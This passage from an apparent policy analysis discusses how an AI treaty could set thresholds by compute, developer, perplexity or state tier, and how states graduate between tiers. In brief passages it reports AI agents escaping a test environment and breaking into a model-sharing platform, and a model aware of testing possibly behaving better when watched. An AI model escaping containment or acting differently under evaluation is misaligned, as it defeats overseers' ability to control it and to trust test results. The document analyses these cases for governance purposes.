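Under a 5 per cent test, D is in the upper tier by location but not by ownership or use, although no chips have moved. The cumulative 90 per cent test depends less on which measure is used. By ownership or use, A, B, C and E together account for only 88 per cent, so D is still needed to reach 90.

Each basis suits a different kind of duty. D controls the land and the electricity supply, and only D can admit inspectors. A can require its company to report the chips it buys, wherever they go. E can require its developer to test models before release. A treaty could therefore count capacity by location for inspections, by ownership for reports on chip stocks, and by use for duties about training, though states would then have three sets of figures to dispute.

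If negotiators will accept only one basis, location is the most practical, because large sites stay in place and outsiders can observe them. However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a system's location does not determine who uses it, since many systems are available remotely.

Use is the hardest basis to verify. Rental contracts are confidential, and customers can switch data centers much faster than owners can relocate them. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used between 1.0 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of computing power in December 2025. Its median estimates for five leading American developers add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the world's stock, so counting only what frontier developers use would leave out most of the chips.

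The same problem arises when researchers from several countries build a model together. Stanford HAI credits the model to every country where one of its authors works, so it can count more than once. A chart by Poleg divides the training compute equally between the countries. This keeps the world total correct but would create a loophole in a treaty. If developers in two states jointly trained a model with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, each state would be credited with 0.8 × 10²⁶, and neither would meet a criterion of 10²⁶.

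A high figure does not prove that a government is in control, whatever the basis for it. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country takes part in. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements, but only one takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a company's headquarters nor activity on a country's territory establishes government control.

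### The Fudan matrix and composite indices

Since each measure captures only part of a state's capacity, it is tempting to combine several. Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, do this for developing countries. They assess five dimensions:

- technical infrastructure, such as data centres, chips and electricity
- innovation and research
- capital and industry
- talent and skills
- institutions and regulation

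They then grade countries as low, medium or medium-high. The scale has no "high" grade because they think virtually no country in the Global South comes close to the United States or China in all areas. China is therefore a benchmark and isn't graded. This is notable because the report comes from a Chinese university and China counts as a developing country under the climate convention.

Cai and Guan sort countries into four types by combining the grade with each country's priorities in governing AI. Nigeria and Kenya are "development-first", with low to medium capability. Malaysia and Indonesia are "rule-balancing", with medium capability. India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates are "sovereignty-shaping", with medium-high capability. Most Pacific and Caribbean island states are "external-embedding", with weak capability. The accompanying table lists each country's ranks for government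 AI readiness and innovation, the share of its people online, its number of data centres and the year of its first AI strategy.

Cai and Guan's matrix helps explain why developing countries want different things from AI governance, but it could not be used to assign legal duties. Uruguay is ahead of South Africa on AI readiness (55th against 65th), innovation (62nd against 69th) and internet access (92 per cent against 78). Yet Uruguay is in the weak group, while South Africa is in the medium-high group, at least on some issues. South Africa does have 64 data centres to Uruguay's 10, and Cai and Guan also weigh policy documents and budgets, but they publish no weights or cut-off scores from which Uruguay could have predicted its group. They deliberately chose a typology over a ranking, and they warn that their data come from different years and that the data centre counts are estimates from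 several sources.

A composite index with published weights would be more predictable, but negotiators would have to agree on the weights. Suppose the upper tier starts at 60 points. State X scores 90 for computing power and 30 for institutions, while state Y scores 40 and 80. With equal weights, both get 60. If computing power counts for 60 per cent of the total, X gets 66 and Y gets 56. If institutions count for 60 per cent, X gets 54 and Y gets 64. The weights alone change which states are in the upper tier. Under the last formula, X has more than twice Y's score for computing power but escapes the heavier duties because its institutions are weak, which gives it a reason to keep them weak.

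Governments would put pressure on whoever calculated the scores. The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranked countries' business rules and imposed no legal duties, yet the Bank ended it in 2021 after reviews found improper changes to the data of four countries, including China and Saudi Arabia.

Composite indices work better for deciding who gets help. The UN identifies the least developed countries by income per person and two composite indices, one for health and education and the other for economic and environmental vulnerability. Listed countries mostly receive benefits, and a country has to agree before the UN adds it, so mistakes are easier to tolerate. An AI treaty could use a broad index to allocate funding and training, and keep a single physical measure, such as H100-equivalents, for the upper tier.

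### States that supply the chips

Taiwan and the Netherlands train few leading models, but frontier AI everywhere depends on their companies. According to Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. The pace of progress in AI hardware effectively depends on the Dutch manufacturer ASML, whose machines print the finest circuits. Memory chips are another bottleneck. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory.

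A test based on installed chips would largely miss this kind of capacity. A separate category makes more sense than adding it to a state's computing power, because a supplier can slow other countries' AI development without being able to train a dangerous model itself. The treaty could define a supplier state as one whose companies make, say, more than a third of the world's output of a listed item, and require it to report shipments and refuse sales to states that break the rules. The list would have to be short, since few of Liu and Turobov's 137 elements are likely to be so concentrated. Suppliers' sales records would also help the other parties check declarations of installed chips.

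Such duties could be expensive for a supplier. Taiwan's exports rose by 44.2 per cent to $574.3 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and data-processing machines made up a third of them (Chatterjee 2026, *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?*). A cap on chip production could hurt Taiwan more than it would hurt many upper-tier states, so Taiwan would have a strong claim to compensation and to a say in setting the cap.

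Taiwan might not be able to join the treaty, because it is not a member of the UN and China, which claims the island, would almost certainly object to admitting it as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem in 2002 by admitting Taiwan as a "separate customs territory". An AI treaty that relied on chip records would need a similar clause, or some other binding arrangement with the authorities in Taipei.

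## Setting duties by the model or the developer

A treaty can also avoid ranking states by giving every party the same duty and applying it only when a model or developer passes a threshold. Suppose every party must ensure that an outside body tests any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If American companies train 30 such models in a year and nobody in Uruguay trains any, the United States must get 30 models tested, while Uruguay only needs to have a law ready.

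This approach is easier politically because no government has to accept a place in a higher or lower class, and nobody has to decide whether China is a developing country. India would come under the duty as soon as one of its developers crossed the threshold, without an amendment. The approach also closes the joint-training loophole that arises when a treaty credits compute to states. A model that two states train together with 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is above a 10²⁶ threshold wherever each part of the training ran.

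The threshold does not settle which state must act when a company from one state trains a model on chips in another. The treaty could require the host state, which controls the chips, to stop a forbidden run, and the home state, which has authority over the company, to enforce the testing. The parties would also have to agree on who sets the threshold and who pays for the treaty body, and their votes and contributions might well be unequal. States that start later could complain that the leading developers built their first large models under no rules, so Pakistan's objection to gatekeeping would remain.

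### Training compute and chip-time

Training compute is the usual measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins. It depends on chips, which inspectors can count. The time that a run takes is:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed used)

MIRI's draft treaty allows up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second, so at full use:

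10²² ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

At a more realistic 40 per cent of peak speed, the owner of an unmonitored cluster would need 18 days to reach the level at which the draft requires approval and monitoring, and five years to complete a forbidden run. Linking 100 of these clusters would cut the time for a forbidden run at peak speed from two years to a week, so the limit on cluster size works only if inspectors can detect clusters that are working together.

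The next table shows how many H100s a developer would need to reach four thresholds in 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed | Where the threshold appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 4 | MIRI's draft, start of monitoring |
| 10²⁴ | About 325 | MIRI's draft, ban |
| 10²⁵ | About 3,250 | EU AI Act |
| 10²⁶ | About 32,500 | California and New York laws |

A site with 32,500 H100s uses tens of megawatts and is hard to hide, while 325 would fit in an ordinary server room. A high threshold is therefore easier to verify but covers fewer models.

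The treaty also has to define what counts as an operation. Nvidia's H100 chip works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using the 8-bit format can halve the time a run takes. On the newer Rubin chips the difference is 4.4-fold, according to Vladimir Nesov's reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

Drafters must also decide which stages of training count toward a computation threshold. A model first learns to predict text in pretraining. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for completing tasks well, usually comes later. Scholefield and colleagues found disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only pretraining or also include the later stages and the computation used to run the model. If it covers only pretraining, developers can avoid the duty by moving computation to the later stages.

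The EU AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, but can argue that the model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it is just as capable, and can change the threshold without new legislation. These duties have applied since August 2025. A similar presumption would make a treaty's threshold less arbitrary, but somebody would have to hear the appeals. Neither American nor Chinese developers would want an official from the other country to decide them.

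### What tests can show, and when

Before training, a developer knows how much compute and data it plans to use and can forecast roughly how well the model will predict text, but it cannot reliably forecast which dangerous abilities the model will have. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, proposed a threshold that included abilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. Scholefield and colleagues note that PauseAI conceded these abilities would be hard to predict and the rule hard to enforce.

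Tests for specific abilities, such as hacking or helping to make a biological weapon, can't be run until the model exists. By then a thief could steal it, and the company may already be using it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of data Anthropic released on 4 December, the company had three unreleased models from August, September and November. The latest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Anthropic was already using the latest model internally, so a treaty that required tests only before public release would not have covered the company's most capable model. The duty to test should begin no later than when a developer first puts a model to work, even if only its own staff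 use it.

Test results also need interpretation. Small changes to the wording of a prompt can change a score considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well without being able to guide a beginner through making a weapon. A failed test is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability, which is less certain when a model can detect that it is being tested.

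Righetti would prefer evidence that could persuade governments to stop a project, such as a randomised trial testing whether a model's help lets non-experts complete the steps towards a bioweapon. Such a trial takes too long to be a routine check. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety. In a treaty between rivals, the burden of proof could decide most cases. A state can delay by withholding access if inspectors must prove danger, and a rival's inspectors can keep finding the evidence insufficient if the developer must prove safety. A deadline for decisions and a panel on which neither side has a majority would limit both kinds of obstruction.

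Compute and tests work best together. Compute can identify the models that need attention before training begins, and test results can then determine whether the developer may continue.

### Revenue, spending and the case for regulating the company

Some risks come from a company's wider activities rather than from any single model. A company that trains frontier models also runs thousands of experiments, stores weights on its servers and uses unreleased systems to speed up its own research. Rules for individual models can miss these activities, whereas rules for the company can cover its security, internal use of AI and response to incidents. Under company rules, a developer can also tell in advance whether it is covered, and it cannot escape by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

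Two American state laws set duties by both the model's training compute and the developer's revenue. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York opened registration under its RAISE Act on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also register and publish a safety framework. California uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which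 takes effect in 2027, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Revenue is easy to audit but measures danger poorly, because a well-funded start-up may have no sales and a government laboratory never will. In late October 2026, two New York legislators introduced a bill, RAISE Act 2.0, that would instead cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that this threshold is meant to include rich companies that have not yet released a product. Covered developers would have to report every quarter how much of their AI research is automated, a duty that makes sense only for a company.

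Four hypothetical developers show how differently these tests work.

| Developer | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP? | Revenue above $500 million? | Spending above $1 billion in three years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company: $40 billion revenue, $6 billion spending, biggest model 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up: no revenue, $3 billion spending, unreleased model of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No | Yes |
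| Efficient laboratory: $50 million revenue, $300 million spending, biggest model 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No | No |
| Defence ministry: no revenue, secret budget, model of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | No | Unknown |

In California and New York, revenue matters only once a developer has crossed the compute threshold. The large company would therefore have no duties under either law, and the start-up would have only the lighter ones. If the efficient laboratory's model were as capable as the others, only testing it would show that.

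Spending is also a flawed measure for a treaty, because a billion dollars buys more research where salaries are low or the state supplies cheap electricity and chips, and a company can shift costs to an affiliate abroad. A treaty could instead count all the computation a developer uses in a year. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations annually. Their owner could split that work into runs of less than 10²⁵ FLOP and never reach the EU's threshold, but a yearly total would reveal the scale of the programme. Inspectors would need records from whoever rents out the chips.

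The White House has used the simplest method, a list of companies. Its Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI head Sam Altman said that laboratories agreed under the accord to establish safety standards and best practices. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

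This list, like any named list, is clear and needs no measurement. But it omits every Chinese developer, as well as Amazon and Microsoft, which own a great deal of computing power. A treaty would also need a way to add new companies.

### How a compute threshold ages

A fixed compute threshold weakens as developers learn to train more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, after t years:

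ability from C FLOP = ability that once took 3ᵗ × C FLOP

After two years, 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what used to take 9 × 10²⁴, and after a little over four years, what used to take 10²⁶. The number of chips that inspectors must look for shrinks at the same rate, so after two years fewer than two chips could do the work of a 16-chip cluster. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, so their draft also restricts research into better training methods. Assuming a smooth trend may also be optimistic. They cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at once.

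The figure of 10²⁶ FLOP dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since then, a developer could now get the same ability with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. California and New York nevertheless adopted the 10²⁶ figure after the order.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic provided direct evidence that this threshold is too high. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Many took considerably less. The figures include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish also said a 10²⁶ threshold on its own had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, in July, AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke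 into a platform for sharing models.

The disclosure concerns "most" models, so it does not show that the strongest ones were below the threshold. Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models, and perhaps Opus 5.5, were above it. He also argues that compute limits may remain useful if the most dangerous abilities still require a lot of compute. But according to 机器之心, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that a developer will be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would still need vast computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This favours counting a developer's total yearly compute as well as its largest run.

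Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish thinks the change would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently, so the proposal is hard to dismiss as self-serving. However, training efficiency improves about threefold a year, so the cut makes up for only about two years of improvement.

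The rate itself may have changed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

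These data do not show that the compute required for a given ability is now falling seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and they do not separate the two causes. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, some of the acceleration is catching up and may not last. Capability scores have not accelerated as much as loss, which METR also found, according to 机器之心. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

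Drafters therefore cannot rely on the compute needed for a given capability falling threefold a year. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a threshold reviewed every t years drifts by a factor of rᵗ between reviews. With a threefold annual fall, a threshold reviewed every year drifts by a factor of 3. With a tenfold fall, the parties would have to meet about every six months to keep the drift that small. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by Heim and Koessler to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which is realistic for a technical body but hardly for a conference of all the parties.

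The parties would also have to agree on whether to raise or lower the threshold over time. As chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary companies will cross a fixed threshold and ask the parties to raise it. But as training gets more efficient, models below the threshold become more capable, which is a reason to lower it. The threshold should rise if the treaty is meant to cover only the few largest projects, whereas a treaty meant to prevent a particular level of danger, such as catastrophe, should lower it. A treaty to prevent catastrophe could lower the threshold automatically by a factor of three each year, unless a technical body found that the evidence supported a different rate. The threshold would then keep falling even during a deadlock.

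### Perplexity as a yardstick

Since compute is a weakening guide to ability, OpenAI has proposed measuring something closer to ability itself. Perplexity expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it has not seen before. If the model gives the N tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

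A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued on 22 November that laboratories should adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Perplexity sums up a wide range of abilities in one number and, unlike most benchmarks, has no obvious point at which models get everything right. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when it is still fairly easy to stop.

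Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on 30 November. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they gave no figure for the first limit, no timetable and no means of enforcement, and did not mention governments. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's results, because the test text is its private code.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to a limit based on loss alone. His most convincing objection is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's models show. The scores here come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

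| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan, quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned that frontier AI laws assumed that larger pretraining was the path to more capable models, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Since then pretraining has sped up again, so a treaty that measured only one stage could have been wrong in either period.

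Kaplan also thinks that developers could evade a loss limit at little cost. A developer could change how it ends pretraining, or train the model partly for another objective, and get a worse loss without a worse final product. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the developer would give up almost no revenue. Making the finished model perform badly would cost it much more.

His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller base models with more intense reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits of four related models, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, had a misalignment score of 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, had 2.67, where lower is better. This evidence is weak because it covers only four models, and 机器之心 notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may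 have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan also acknowledges the opposing risk that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

He proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the laboratories would check the results. These measures cover more of the danger than loss does, but most are available only after training.

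Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share several of these concerns in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but they still favour a perplexity limit as one part of a wider system. In their extreme example of gaming the limit, a developer builds a very capable model that never produces the letter Z, so its perplexity is infinite. Auditors would notice that, but they would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using, so progress could jump if the limit ended or someone stole the methods. They still think the delay would probably be worthwhile.

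Such a limit would be harder to run between states than between companies. The parties would need a shared test text, in Chinese as well as English, that no developer had trained on, and a rule for comparing models that divide text into tokens differently. Inspectors would also need access to unfinished models, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. A treaty could begin by requiring developers to measure their models' loss on the shared text and report it confidentially, while basing the binding duties on compute and on tests of the finished model. If the reported loss fell much faster than compute grew, the technical body would have reason to lower the compute threshold before its next scheduled review.

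## Moving states between tiers as their capacity grows

If a treaty sorts states into tiers, some will outgrow their tier as their capacity increases. Graduation is the move of such a state into a tier with heavier duties. The treaty needs a rule for graduation because states seldom have a reason to ask for heavier duties.

### The parts of a graduation rule

A drafter first defines the trigger, the event that starts a state's move between tiers. A move can start when the state reaches a threshold, such as 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or when the state requests it. A threshold also needs a measuring period, because one year's count may contain an error or reflect a temporary jump.

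Someone then has to decide whether a state has met the trigger. A secretariat can do the arithmetic, an expert committee can weigh the figures, or a conference of all the parties can vote. The climate convention also gives the state a veto, because Article 4(2)(f) allows changes to the convention's lists only "with the approval of the Party concerned".

Notice is the time between that decision and the date the new duties take effect. A government may need it to pass laws, hire staff and find money. Some duties, such as declaring large data centres, need hardly any preparation, so they can start sooner.

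A state should also be able to contest the figure, for instance because someone counted the same chips twice or credited it with chips that the treaty assigns to another state. A panel with a short deadline could settle these disputes. If a government accepts the figure but says it is not ready and wants more time, the treaty should handle that request separately. Otherwise, every dispute about chips will turn into a request for delay.

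The last part is moving states to a lower tier. A state can lose capacity through war, sanctions or the sale of its chips, and its share of the world total can fall because others build faster.

### Moving by request

The parties to the UN climate convention cannot move a state between its lists without that state's consent. Türkiye was put in both annexes in 1992 because it was already a member of the OECD, although it was much poorer than most of the other members. It stayed out of the convention and asked to leave both lists, then in 2000 narrowed its request to Annex II, whose members owe financial help. The other parties agreed in 2001, and Türkiye joined in 2004, twelve years after governments had adopted the convention.

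Kazakhstan, by contrast, asked to join Annex I in 1999, but the parties never adopted the amendment. It then used the convention's opt-in for states outside the annex, which, as Badanova explains, made it an Annex I party for the purposes of the Kyoto Protocol. Kazakhstan still had no emissions limit, because setting one required another amendment. The Doha Amendment of 2012 set one, but it entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The parties adopted a limit for Belarus in 2006, but too few ratified the amendment for it to take effect.

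Depledge (2009), in *The road less travelled*, examined all three cases and blamed onerous procedures, contentious politics and worries about the environment. The environmental worry was real because emissions in Belarus and Kazakhstan had collapsed along with the Soviet economy, so a limit near the 1990 level would have given them spare allowances to sell. Depledge still wanted easier procedures for countries willing to take on a limit.

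All of these states asked to move. No state has joined the climate convention's list of developed countries against its will, which is unsurprising given the veto. Rajamani adds that the parties originally placed themselves on the lists.

The ozone treaty has no such veto in its text, but its parties have also moved states mostly at the states' own request. They reclassified South Africa as a developing country in 1997, on the understanding that it would not ask the treaty's fund to pay for duties it already had as a developed country. Slovenia (2000), Malta (2004) and Romania (2007) left the developing-country group, which has later deadlines. All three were joining or had just joined the European Union, whose rules on these chemicals were stricter, so they gave up very little. Singapore and South Korea are still in the group.

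When the parties extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, they split the old groups instead of moving states between them. Most developing countries had to freeze their consumption in 2024, but India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states have until 2028. Among the developed countries, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan got smaller early cuts. Hot countries got later dates because people there depend on air conditioning, but this gives Qatar four years longer than Haiti. The amendment has no test for moving a state from one of these groups to another.

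### Leaving the list of least developed countries

The UN has a test for moving countries off its list of least developed countries, described in *The Least Developed Country Category* (2024) by UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department. A country qualifies to leave if it passes the exit threshold on two of the list's three measures at two successive reviews held three years apart. A committee of experts hears the country's views and makes a recommendation, the UN's Economic and Social Council endorses it, and the General Assembly takes note. The country then has three years to prepare, or up to five in special circumstances, and keeps all its benefits during that time.

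Bangladesh met the UN's criteria for leaving the least developed country category in 2018 and again in 2021. Because of the pandemic, the General Assembly gave it five years to prepare instead of three and set its exit for 24 November 2026, according to the UN's *Graduation of Bangladesh, Lao People’s Democratic Republic and Nepal*. By the 2024 review, its income per person was $2,684, more than twice the exit threshold of $1,306, and it passed the other two tests comfortably.

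In February 2026 Bangladesh's government asked for more time before graduating from least developed country (LDC) status. The UN's *Bangladesh graduation status* records that the experts thought an extension appropriate, provided that Bangladesh made significant progress on domestic reforms. At the end of October the General Assembly moved the graduation date to 24 November 2029, eleven years after the country first met the criteria. Bangladesh stood to lose duty-free and quota-free access to the European market when it graduated, according to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026).

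Nepal got the same extension. Its officials had warned that losing trade preferences could affect employment in productive sectors by up to 35 per cent, according to IANS's *UN extends Nepal, Bangladesh’s LDC graduation preparatory period to 2029* (2026). Laos had the same deadline and left the LDC category on time (WTO, 2026). The first country to leave was Botswana in 1994, according to UN DESA's *The LDC category after the 2024 triennial review* (2025), and Laos was only the ninth. Yet 15 countries met the exit criteria at the 2024 review (UN DESA, 2025).

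The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Bangladesh's LDC Graduation* argues that a deferral moves the deadline but leaves the work undone, since Bangladesh did not make enough use of its first extension. That seems right, but a delay does little harm when the list only grants benefits, because importing countries just forgo some tariffs for three more years. Giving a state with a fast-growing AI industry three extra years of lighter obligations could do much more harm.

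A slow process has the advantage of catching mistakes. Angola qualified to leave on income alone, largely because of oil, under an exception for countries far above the ordinary income threshold. The General Assembly scheduled its exit and then deferred it. By 2024, Angola's income per person had fallen to $2,027, below the $3,912 that the exception then required. According to notes to the OECD's list of aid recipients, it no longer met the criteria.

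### The thousand-dollar line

One rule in world trade law moves states between tiers almost entirely by arithmetic. The WTO's agreement on subsidies bans export subsidies but exempts a list of poorer members. Ministers decided in 2001 that a member stays on the list until its income per person reaches $1,000, in 1990 dollars, for three consecutive years. If its income later falls below that level, it returns to the list. The WTO's staff do the calculation, and members don't vote on the result.

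The WTO's *Annex VII(b) of the Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (2013) shows how the rule works in practice. Of the 21 members it covers, five had been above the threshold for three years and were no longer on the list, and others had come close.

| Member | 2009 ($) | 2010 ($) | 2011 ($) | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 1,023 | 1,041 | 1,066 | No |
| Guyana | 1,003 | 1,013 | 928 | Yes |
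| Indonesia | 944 | 1,097 | 1,125 | Yes |
| India | 871 | 926 | 966 | Yes |

Guyana was above the threshold for two years and then below it for one, so its count of years above the threshold started again. India crossed the threshold permanently a few years later, and the notice turned out to be the weak point of the rule.

The agreement gave some developing countries eight years to phase out their export subsidies, but it was unclear whether a country leaving the list got eight years of its own. India argued that its eight years began in 2017 (Regulating for Globalization, 2019). The United States disagreed and brought a case, which *Leveling the Playing Field* (Dhingra and Meyer, 2021) links to India's loss of the exemption. The judges counted the eight years from the start of the WTO (*India-Export-Related Measures*, 2019), so the period had ended in 2003, long before India could have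 used it. They told India to withdraw the subsidies within 90 to 180 days (Reuters, *WTO panel rules India export subsidies illegal, upholds US case*, 2019). India appealed, but the appeals court stopped working the next month, and the two governments settled in 2023.

So a country that had waited years to cross a precisely measured threshold had no time to adjust once it did. A drafter can avoid this with one sentence stating that each state's notice period starts on the date it graduates.

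### When states choose their own level

China has shown how a state can take on more obligations without changing its category. In September 2025 it announced that it would seek no new special treatment in current and future WTO negotiations. Fortune (2025) reported that this removed a point of contention with the United States over reforming the organisation. But China kept its existing rights and its status as a developing country. In a position paper quoted by Kanth (2025) in *Trade*, it denied that the decision sets "any precedent" for its treatment under other treaties. Several negotiators told Kanth that the decision might not mean much, since the WTO was negotiating so little. The United States raised sharp concerns about China's position two weeks later, according to Third World Network.

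The denial is another reason not to use the label "developing country" to define an AI treaty's tiers. If the upper tier is for states with more than a given share of computing power, China can accept heavier duties and still call itself a developing country, much as it did in Geneva.

The Paris Agreement relies on self-selection throughout, but under Article 4(3) each party's new climate plan "will represent a progression" beyond the last. "Will" expresses an expectation, whereas treaties use "shall" for firm duties. Parties must explain why their plans are fair, but Rajamani finds that they pick largely self-serving indicators. The five-yearly review assesses only collective progress, so it does not single out states that have done too little. A party can also leave, as the United States did in 2020 and again in January 2026.

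In an AI treaty, a rule against backsliding would still be useful for duties that states take on voluntarily, such as paying more into a fund or testing models for their neighbours, but it would not bring a reluctant state into the upper tier.

### Automatic movement or a vote

Badanova asks whether a state's category should change by political decision, by the state's own declaration, or automatically as its circumstances change. The International Court of Justice did not settle this question in its climate opinion.

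Experience with earlier treaties favours moving states between tiers automatically. Egypt and India came off a WTO list under a numerical rule, though India plainly wanted to stay on it, whereas no state has been moved against its will under the climate convention, which requires the state's consent. A government can also foresee an automatic change and plan for it. If the change were put to a vote, the government would lobby its allies and trade favours, and its rivals might vote to promote it just to burden it.

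There is still a case for a vote. Governments broadly accept the World Bank's income figures, but nobody yet produces chip counts that are as widely accepted. A formula can also give an unreasonable result, for example when a state crosses the threshold because of one large computer used only for weather forecasting.

A state agrees to the formula when it ratifies the treaty, so parliaments' reluctance to bind future governments is a weaker objection than it looks. The Montreal Protocol works in a similar way. Tightening the schedule for a chemical the protocol already covers takes a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds all parties six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it.

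A reasonable compromise is to move a state up automatically once the technical body publishes figures showing that it meets the criterion, unless three-quarters of the other parties vote within 60 days to block the move. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets short-notice inspections go ahead unless a large majority blocks them. If the parties decided that the criterion itself was wrong, they could change it for all states at a scheduled review.

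### State F reaches the upper tier

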